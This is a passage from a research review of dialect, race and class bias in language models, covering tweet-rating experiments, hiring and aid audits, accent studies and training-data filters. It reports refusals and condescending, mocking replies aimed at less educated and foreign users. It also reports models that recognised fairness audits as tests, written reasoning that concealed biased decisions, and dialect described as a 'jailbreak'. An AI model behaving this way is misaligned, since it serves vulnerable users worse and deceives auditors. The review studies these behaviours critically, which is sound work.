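| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

The largest gaps are mostly in scores for the language itself, such as how articulate or sophisticated it is. The gaps in intelligence scores are smaller but in the same direction in all three models. GPT-4.0-mini's incoherence scores favor AAE, although the paper's text describes the model as favoring SAE on negative traits. Either the text omits an exception or somebody swapped the two numbers.

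Comparison probably enlarges the gap because it makes the dialect stand out. A model that rates a single tweet can also consider its topic, mood and length, and rounding to a whole number may hide a slight preference for SAE. For example, hypothetical scores of 3.2 and 2.8 would both become 3. When a model scores two versions of a tweet together, their content is the same, so it has little besides the wording on which to base a difference. Kondapally and colleagues add that the models treat opposing traits as linked, so a tweet that loses points for politeness tends to gain them for rudeness.

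There is also a statistical reason to expect a larger d when models rate both tweets in one answer. Two separate ratings each contain random variation, which inflates the standard deviation in the formula, whereas two ratings in one answer may share some of that variation. This cannot explain the whole increase, because the scores themselves moved apart. When the models rated tweets alone, they gave the lowest sophistication score to AAE tweets 2,576 more times than to SAE tweets. When they rated the tweets side by side, the difference was 4,211.

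The design does not fully isolate the effect of comparison. The prompt for single tweets refers only to "the content", but the side-by-side prompt requests scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2". That wording may have encouraged the models to judge the writers as well as the tweets. Llama also refused 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of SAE tweets when they were presented alone, usually on the ground that it should not profile people. It refused only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results come from partly different tweets.

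As in the 2024 study, the pairs differ in more than grammar. In one pair, the SAE tweet has "upstairs", full punctuation and "Night night", while the AAE tweet has "up stairs", almost no punctuation and "nite nite". Their incoherence scores were 2 and 5 respectively, but the AAE tweet's higher score might reflect its punctuation rather than its missing "is".

Cohen's d can also miss unfairness. If a model favors SAE by a point in one pair and AAE by a point in the next, the mean difference is zero, even though dialect may have affected both judgments. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute differences, a measure they call the counterfactual fairness gap. Llama had the largest gaps when tweets appeared alone, up to 0.27 on a normalized scale, which they took as a sign that it was especially sensitive to dialect. But Llama was also the least consistent of the three models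 when asked the same question again, and inconsistent scoring can produce a gap even between two copies of one tweet. The fairness gap is therefore useful for showing that a model may treat individual writers arbitrarily, but Cohen's d is better evidence of prejudice against AAE.

### An attempt to train the bias away

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to repair Llama with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same answer when only a protected feature of the text changes. They used the score Llama had given each SAE tweet on its own as the target score for both versions of the tweet. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and kept the main model fixed.

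For tweets rated alone, d shrank on about half of the traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In the introduction, the team lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but in the results section it reports that the gaps on both grew. There, it says the training reduced the gaps in laziness, unsophistication and incoherence.

When the model compared tweets side by side, the training reduced the gap on only four traits and increased it on eight, including intelligence, articulation and laziness. The adapter was trained on scores for single tweets, and what it learned evidently did not carry over to comparisons. An employer who tested the adapted model on one applicant at a time could see some improvement and then use it to rank a shortlist, which requires the kind of comparison where most of the gaps had grown.

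As a side effect, the training reduced refusals from 42% to about 5% for AAE and from 39% to about 3% for SAE, so the model rated people's tweets for stupidity and laziness far more often. Fewer refusals make a study easier to run, but refusing may have been the more responsible answer.

The method also treats the score for SAE as correct. The team chose that score because the untrained model was less negative about SAE, but denies that SAE should be the norm. The team also concedes that a model can learn to produce equal scores while keeping the associations behind its original ones.

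Another remedy, which required no retraining, was to add two sentences to the prompt telling the model that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its evaluation. This sometimes worked better than the training, but the results varied more with the wording and from run to run. Other ways of retraining models may work better than either remedy.

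### Naming a dialect and naming a race

In the 2024 study, recent models responded far more favorably when the prompt named Black people than when it contained AAE. Kondapally and colleagues found, by contrast, that telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini which tweet was in which dialect widened the gaps between dialects in side-by-side comparisons.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweet with a word such as "Black", which removed the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added a sentence identifying its dialect, so the models had two cues to the dialect instead of one. A dialect's name also has different associations from a race's. Developers have trained chatbots to speak well of Black people, but that training may have little effect on how they respond to the name of a dialect that schools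 have long marked as wrong.

When Llama and DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets one at a time, d was smaller with labels than without them, so Kondapally and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that labels intensify bias "across all models and traits". The labeled side-by-side prompt printed in the paper also puts the SAE tweet first. If the team always used that order, a tendency to score the second text lower would have looked like prejudice against AAE.

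Stronger evidence about naming a dialect comes from Germany, where more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with openly available weights and GPT-5 Mini on seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. The team took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles written in these dialects, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German and asked a native speaker to correct the translations. Each prompt introduced two writers, either by quoting a dialect passage and its translation or by stating only that one person writes in a dialect such as Alemannic and the other in standard German. The team shuffled the order of the writers.

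In the first task, the models assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five adjectives, such as "uneducated", fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, and the other five fitted its opposite. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If a model gives each writer five adjectives, and four of the dialect writer's fit the stereotype and four of the standard writer's fit the opposite, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Random assignment averages 0, and a perfect match with the stereotype scores 1.

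In the second task the models wrote short profiles of both people and then decided between them, for example which to send to a stall hiring psychiatrists and which to a stall hiring farmworkers. Every model showed significant bias in both tasks, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently gave dialect speakers the jobs that need less education. Both tasks force a choice, so a slight but steady preference can produce a high score, though an unbiased model would still average zero.

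Models showed more bias when the dialect was named than when it was quoted, which agrees with Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side results but rests on a cleaner design. One likely reason is that a model given the label does not have to recognize the dialect from the text, which it may fail to do with a passage of Saterfrisian. The label also describes a habit, while a passage shows only how somebody wrote once.

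In the adjective task, the models associated German dialect speakers with unfriendliness, although surveys find that Germans consider them friendly. In the decision task, the models followed human stereotypes on all six traits, including friendliness. The six stereotypes are not equally unfair. Dialects are more common in the countryside, so a guess that a Bavarian speaker lives in a village has some statistical support, but that hardly justifies steering the person away from a city apartment.

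### Race or prestige

The German results show that models can be biased against a dialect whose stigma comes more from its association with peasants and villages than from race. Many Americans associate AAE both with Black people and with a lack of education. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, designed an experiment to separate these two associations. They presented it in October 2026 as *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. The title alludes to the biblical story in which people were killed for mispronouncing "shibboleth".

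Researchers compared SAE and AAE with Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning and collected over half a million scores from ten open-weight models, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). The scores measured how strongly each model linked a speaker to words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable". The models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

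The two Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige, because both suggest speakers from the same country but only one is a standard. If a model responded only to inferred race, it should treat them about equally. If it responded only to prestige, it should treat Nigerian Standard English about as well as SAE, and Pidgin badly. The comparison is imperfect because Pidgin differs from SAE far more than AAE does and probably makes up little of the training text, so its unfamiliarity alone could lead a model to respond unfavorably. Orji told Dalhousie News that any difference must come from "the dialect and nothing else". He is right that meaning can't explain a difference, but familiarity or formality could.

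Abdullah and Orji chose housing partly because of the telephone experiments that Baugh, Massey and their colleagues had run on American landlords. Housing also let them vary the closeness of the relationship. The models judged each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate, since a person may accept a stranger as a neighbor but not as a roommate. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's output will not catch the bias because it lies in the probabilities of words. That may be true of the subtlest cases, but Törnberg and Kondapally's team both found dialect bias in plain written answers, so an auditor mainly needs to include the dialects in the tests.

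### Answers and accents

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 reply to texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models tended to answer in standard English, and native speakers found recurring problems, including stereotyping, in the replies to nonstandard varieties. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) confirms that newer models still perform worse on some dialects.

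Many voice products turn speech into text before passing it to a language model, so transcription errors end up in the model's input. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026), a study of speakers from the Pacific Northwest, found the most pronounced effects for African American speakers in every transcription system it covered. It attributes these effects mainly to pronunciation, and less to vocabulary and grammar. A Black speaker who uses standard grammar may therefore still get a worse transcript.

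Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues evaluated 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. They dispute the common assumption that larger and more universal models steadily reduce such gaps.

Newer models process recordings directly, so an accent can influence the answer even if the model understands every word. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much a speaker's accent changes these models' answers on five tasks. The researchers then repeated the test with a second collection of recordings, from 24 speakers with different first languages. Accent made the most difference when the models gave advice (an average score of 8.25) and the least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models that were most biased on the first collection also tended to be most biased on the second (a rank correlation of 0.76), which suggests that the differences between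 models are real.

The low score for job candidates is mildly reassuring, but the result for advice is more worrying than it may appear, since users who get worse advice because of their accent never hear the advice other people get.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares the answers that three speech models gave to speakers with six English accents. The researchers had a language model judge the answers and checked its judgments against those of 18 people. When answers were rated one at a time, their helpfulness differed only modestly between accents. The gap between the best-served and worst-served accents was 0.59 points in LFM2-Audio and 0.14 in Qwen3-Omni. In direct comparisons, answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The models were almost equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for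 respectfulness ended in ties, so a check for rudeness would have missed the difference.

Here the side-by-side method was used to detect bias in answers that the speech models had already given, whereas in Kondapally and colleagues' experiment it changed the judgments themselves. It did not settle whether the answers were biased, because when the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from small groups, the results for no accent differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. The evidence for unequal advice is thus weaker than the evidence that models are biased against written AAE, and much of it concerns people who learned English as a second language. Tests of foreign accents cannot replace tests of AAE, which has its own pronunciation and stereotypes.

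## How outputs change with a name, a stated race or a sign of class

Dialect is one cue to a person's race or class. Others can include the name and college on a résumé, the race and income stated in a medical record, and the job or schooling someone mentions when asking a chatbot for help. Researchers have tested how these cues change models' decisions and advice, and the results conflict far more than those for dialect. In hiring tests, several recent models favor Black applicants.

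### How an audit works

Most of these tests copy an experiment on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. In their 2004 paper, résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The economists had assigned the names themselves, so the applicants' qualifications could not explain the gap. An auditor of a language model likewise keeps the request constant, changes one cue and compares the outcomes.

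Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and asks of each whether to interview the applicant. These are invented results:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 600 | 20 |
| White name: no | 10 | 370 |

The model accepts 620 applicants with white names and 610 with Black names, so the gap is 62% − 61%, or 1 percentage point. It comes entirely from the 30 pairs in which the two answers differ. If race made no difference, those 30 would split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

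χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is 20 and c is 10, so the result is 81/30, or 2.7. That is below 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the result would be 32.7, far above the threshold. An audit may therefore find no significant bias only because it used too few pairs.

### Names on résumés

Gao and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on 14 models from eight developers. For each of 6,006 real American job ads, they made four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and asked every model for a one-word decision.

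The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the applicant with the white name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine significantly favored Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 also favored men over women, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favored women, by as much as 5.80 points.

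Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, citing a field experiment at 108 large companies. That figure compares applicants for similar jobs at the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap in the same experiment as 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

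The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues attribute it to changes in post-training, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists a 2023 audit in which another model, Claude 2.0, already favored women and minorities, so the developer may matter as much as the date. The reversal would also fit Törnberg's suggestion that developers have corrected the most visible bias, if they overcorrected it.

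An average gap can also hide how often a name changes the answer. Llama 3.1 gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences canceled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Many of them were probably arbitrary reactions to particular names or small instabilities in the model rather than preferences for a race, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of one.

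### Why audits disagree

Details of the prompt that have nothing to do with race can create a racial gap. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with simple hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. It then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

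The bias depended on combinations of prompt details, in ways that would be hard to predict. When the prompt included information about Meta, the owner of Facebook, and asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under that rule.) Removing the talk of diversity from Meta's description, which Karvonen and Marks suspected had caused the bias, made little difference. The main results are averages over four different warnings against discrimination, so they can't be used to tell whether the warnings pushed the models toward Black candidates.

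Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer reading it would have seen only ordinary comments about qualifications and no sign of the bias.

The direction of gender bias can also depend on the task. Lukk describes a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose candidates with female names more often when selecting among several, but set lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when considering one person at a time. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. All five models gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. The racial differences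 were less consistent across models.

Besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers had added words such as "decisive" to those male résumés and "empathetic" to the female ones, to imitate how people often describe men and women. To separate the effects of the two cues, they then paired male names with the female wording, and the reverse, on 300 résumés. Male wording raised the pay estimate in every model tested. A male name and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Where the effect of the name and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the pay gap.

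Lukk tested whether the format of the question could explain the conflicting results. In that study, 14 models judged requests for charitable aid, such as help with rent, from people with white, Black, Hispanic or Asian names. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they scored people with Black names 0.09 points higher than people with white names. When they ranked several requests, they put people with Asian names 0.067 positions lower than people with white names and showed no bias for or against Black names. These effects are tiny, and the stated reason for the need mattered much more. When the models divided $10,000, they gave people whose hardship had an outside cause $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves.

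When the requests differed only in the names, which made the purpose of the test obvious, nearly all the models divided the money equally. When each name came with a different story, equal division became rare and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. This may be right, but the measure exaggerates the contrast. Like the counterfactual fairness gap, it ignores direction, so random variation alone makes it positive, while equal division makes it zero.

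Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked for such problems by including comparisons in which all the candidates had names from the same group. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Black names still had a slight advantage in hiring ratings of 0.047 points, about half the advantage Lukk found. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference.

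Their results also weaken Lukk's explanation of the equal division. The models gave tied ranks to applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name, and also to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so they may be treating equal qualifications equally. But when asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described both kinds of comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they treat applicants fairly in general or only when a request looks like a test.

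When a name is the only cue in a plain request, racial bias in recent models is therefore small and more often favors Black people than white people. This doesn't show that a hiring system would be unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and larger gaps like those Karvonen and Marks found could still appear in prompts full of company details. A model may also fail to infer race or ethnicity from a name. Keita and colleagues tested this with résumés that listed ethnic affiliations as well as names. Four models identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but they identified the white versions only 8% of the time and usually answered that they could not tell.

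### Income, education and other signs of class

Class has received less attention. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) lists a few older tests, including SilverSpoon, in which models' moral judgments about poor people's dilemmas agreed with those of better-off annotators. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 240 decisions involving people of different classes. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% to 33.75%, too widely for any general claim about AI and class to fit all 13 models. Bias was about ten times as common in judgments about lifestyle as in decisions about education. The models' safeguards seem to work better against open discrimination than against stereotypes about how people live.

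A patient's income can change the care a model recommends. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes than for those with middle or low incomes. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for some groups, including patients identified as Black or homeless. More treatment can also be a form of inequality, since an unnecessary invasive procedure is a harm.

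*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found biases linked to income and health insurance more often than biases linked to education. Qwen, for example, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones. A doctor might have practical reasons to consider insurance, so differences based on insurance are harder to judge than differences based on race or a name.

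These experiments test how a model treats people other than its user. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that auditors should also test how a model treats its user, because a model that never rejects a Black applicant may still give some users vaguer career advice. In a case study with Chilean names, the vocabulary, tone and content of three models' answers varied with the user's name, most consistently in answers about employment.

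The best-known experiment on users concerns education. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and SciQ, which contains science exam questions. They put a short biography of the user before each question and compared the models' answers with those given without one.

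On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. On the science questions, the evidence was strong only for Claude, and GPT-4's decline for less educated users was not significant. Accuracy generally fell most for non-native speakers with little education. The correct answers to these questions do not depend on who asks, so a user's background cannot justify the difference.

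Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The other two models did not refuse these users more often. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in less than 1% of its refusals to educated users. Some refusals imitated broken English. Claude also withheld answers about nuclear power, anatomy and other topics from less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

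It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary users. Few people begin a science question with a life story, and language models wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit are caricatures. Developers have also replaced all three models. The experiment remains relevant because chatbots now save facts about their users and add them to later conversations, much as the experiment added a biography to each question.

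### How people of different classes use chatbots

Most people reveal their class indirectly, through what they ask and how they phrase it. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had written to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10, which the researchers divided into lower class (1 to 3), middle class (4 to 7) and upper class (8 to 10).

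Upper-class participants used chatbots more often, and both upper- and middle-class participants used them more for work and learning. They asked more often for help with writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class participants more often wanted entertainment, brainstorming or general knowledge. Requests differed even on the same subject. On money, one lower-class participant asked how to reduce debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest.

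The wording differed less than the topics. Lower-class prompts averaged 27.0 words, middle-class prompts 22.3 and upper-class prompts 18.4. Lower-class prompts also used slightly more concrete words, averaging 2.66 on a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.57 for upper-class prompts. According to the paper's abstract, lower-class users also treat chatbots more like people, for example by writing "hello" and "thank you", but in the results section this difference is not statistically significant.

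A simple word-counting program could guess a writer's class from a prompt somewhat better than chance, though far from reliably. It scored 39 on an accuracy measure that weights the three classes equally, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. A large language model could presumably use the same clues. But Bassignana and colleagues studied the prompts and not the answers, so their survey does not establish that chatbots serve lower-class users worse. It does suggest how worse service could go unnoticed, because standard tests of models concentrate on tasks such as summarizing and mathematics, for which the richer participants used chatbots more.

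In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write prompts asking for help with spending, saving and investing. They then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, replacing the financial facts in the prompts with those of the simulated people. Prompts from people who knew more about finance led to about 5% more wealth on average at age 60 than prompts from people who knew less, mainly because the model advised the less knowledgeable group to hold less stock. That advice could be sensible caution, since stocks are risky, but the gap came from how people asked, not from their finances.

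The team also separated what people write from how the model reacts to who they are. They added a statement that the writer was a man or a woman to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two thirds of the gender gap in recommended stock funds remained when men's and women's prompts had the same label, so that part came from what they had written. The other third came from the label, because the model recommended more stock when the same prompt was labeled as a man's. When the team stated a race instead, the advice hardly changed.

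Ignoring a user's gender would remove only a third of the gap, the part that comes from the label. To reduce the rest, a chatbot would have to ask about things the user left out or explain options the user did not know to request.

### Where race, class and education overlap

Many of these experiments cannot show which characteristic a model responded to. Americans associate some distinctively Black names with poverty, so a lower score for such a name could reflect either race or class. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. Abeliuk and colleagues give the Chilean example of the name María Quispe, which suggests both an ethnic group and a social position.

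Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in a college alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Models favored candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but a college still conveys prestige as well as race.

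In the biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, a user who has little schooling, speaks limited English and lives in a small village differs from a professor in class, education, language and country all at once. The researchers varied some of these traits separately, but "less educated" in their results is close to "poor", and no experiment on such a biography can isolate income. Because African American English suggests class as well as race, a penalty for its habitual "be" may be partly a class penalty.

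Abeliuk and colleagues argue that auditors should accept the mixture of cues, because real people have all their characteristics at once. They are right if the aim is to find out whether a group of users gets worse answers. A developer who wants to correct the problem also needs to know which cues cause it, and can find out by varying them independently, as Keita and colleagues did with names and descriptions.

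### Stated and implied identity

A person can reveal the same identity by stating it or by the way they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the two in over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (8 billion). The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated that he was a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others he said nothing about himself and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or SAE.

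Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come only from Gemma. Stating that the user was Black raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was white. Refusals were much rarer when the prompt did not state an identity. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. They also conclude that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

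Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Almost 98% of the 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. The outright refusals were most common when the user said he was white. These are some of the counts of evasions, each from roughly 2,200 prompts:

| What the prompt revealed | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Stated that the user was Black | 630 |
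| Instruction in AAE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Instruction in SAE, no stated identity | 95 |
| Instruction in Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

The prompt in AAE got slightly more evasions than the plain prompt in SAE. The drop in evasions came mostly from leaving out the personal introduction, and dialect had little effect, except perhaps in Singlish. Many evasions may also have come from confusion about an unfinished sentence rather than caution about a sensitive topic. Still, Gemma completed some sentences for a user who said he was white but evaded them for one who said he was Black or Singaporean, which is troubling because the introductions were otherwise identical.

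The researchers also measured how closely the responses matched the original Wikipedia text, using a score that compares meaning as well as exact words. On this score, where 1 is a perfect match, responses to users who said they were Black were 0.008 lower than responses to users who said they were white, and responses to users who said they were Singaporean were 0.010 lower. When users stated no identity, responses to AAE scored 0.003 lower than responses to SAE, and responses to Singlish scored 0.007 higher. These differences are statistically significant, but so small that readers would probably not notice most of them. Similarity to Wikipedia is an incomplete measure of quality, since a sentence can have many good endings.

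Tone also varied. A program that estimates how negatively a text portrays people rated responses to users who stated a minority identity as slightly less negative than responses to users who said they were white, and responses to AAE and Singlish as slightly more negative than responses to SAE. In one case, the models wrote vaguely about a politician's legal trouble when users said they were Black or Singaporean, but mentioned his conviction and prison sentence when the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías interpret the blunter answers as a loss of protection, although in this example the blunter answer was also more informative.

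For the dialect prompts, the researchers wrote one short instruction in each dialect with the help of a language model and checked it against descriptions by linguists, but no native speakers wrote the prompts. They left the sentence openings in standard English. The results for AAE therefore depend on a single artificial sentence, and a real user's whole message might produce a different response.

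Results for one cue may not hold for another. GPT-4 associated the word "Black" with favorable adjectives in the matched-guise experiments, but Gemma gave more evasive replies to users who said they were Black. A model can describe a group favorably and still give its members poor answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels can lead to different conclusions about a model's bias even when they signal the same race or gender.

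## Where in training the dialect gap arises

A math problem has the same answer in every dialect, so it tests for unequal service more cleanly than advice or tone does. Language models solve fewer such problems when they are worded in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). The cause could lie in the choice of training text, tokenization, pre-training or post-training. Researchers have examined all these stages, but mostly by measuring finished models. Such measurements show where AAE and SAE differ, but not necessarily which difference makes the answers worse.

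### The same problem in two dialects

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a test built from 1,216 existing problems in programming, logic, math and planning. The researchers hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite the problems without changing the answers. The speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who do not speak AAE checked that no numbers or conditions were missing. In late 2024, 13 models solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE.

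*The Dialect Tax*, published in August 2026, repeated the test with eight models on a corrected, multiple-choice version. Every model still did worse on AAE, whether or not it reasoned step by step before answering. These are some of the percentages of correct answers from the two studies:

| Model | Year of study | Step-by-step reasoning | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | no | 83.2 | 71.6 |
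| GPT-4o | 2024 | yes | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| o1 | 2024 | yes | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | yes | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2026 | yes | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | no | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | yes | 91.1 | 88.0 |

Scores from the two years are not directly comparable because the questions changed, but Llama 3.1's gap was nearly the same on both versions. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the problems wrong in SAE and 12% in AAE, so even this 3-point gap would give a user who writes in AAE about a third more wrong answers.

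The largest gap in the table depends heavily on the prompt. About four fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap came from the planning problems, on which its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When Lin and colleagues told it to think step by step, the planning gap shrank to 10 points. They also told several models to restate each problem in SAE before solving it. This generally raised accuracy on the AAE problems, but not to the level the models reached on the SAE problems without restating them.

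Unfamiliar spelling explains only part of the gap. Lin and colleagues added typos to the SAE problems until the text was as hard to predict as AAE, and the larger models still did worse on AAE. Using rules to insert AAE grammar also lowered accuracy, but never as much as the speakers' rewriting did. The speakers had changed whole phrases as well as grammar, for example replacing "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". In one programming task, GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and did not identify the last word as the required function name.

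Only one person rewrote each problem, and some of the rewritten phrases may be vaguer than the originals, in which case part of the gap comes from lost information. The 2026 version also corrected the grammar of some SAE questions, which could widen the gap if the AAE versions did not get equivalent corrections. Still, the gap appears in every model family and both versions of the test, so it probably does not come from a few bad questions.

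### What filters remove from the training text

The simplest explanation is that models learn from very little AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of pre-training text with a classifier that estimates how likely a document is to be in AAE. The share of documents it labeled as AAE ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. OpenAI and Meta have not released the training text for GPT-4o and Llama 3, so outsiders cannot run the same search on it.

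Developers filter web text because much of it is spam, obscenity or gibberish. The creators of C4, a widely used collection, discarded every page that contained a word from a block list. Deas and colleagues counted the AAE documents in C4 with and without this step. The filter cut their number by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by only about 8%. This is good evidence that the filter made AAE scarcer, because the two versions differ in nothing else.

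The block list also changed which AAE features were common. The missing "is" or "are" was the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterwards. Training on the filtered text would therefore expose a model to less AAE and a different mix of its features.

Many developers now use automatic classifiers in place of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on web pages in both dialects, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE pages. This result is weaker than the one for the block list because the pages were not translations of each other. The AAE pages were shorter on average and probably covered different topics, and either difference might have affected the results.

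Most of the filters scored transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation higher than tweets and hip-hop lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so relaxing the filters would mostly bring back other kinds of text. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

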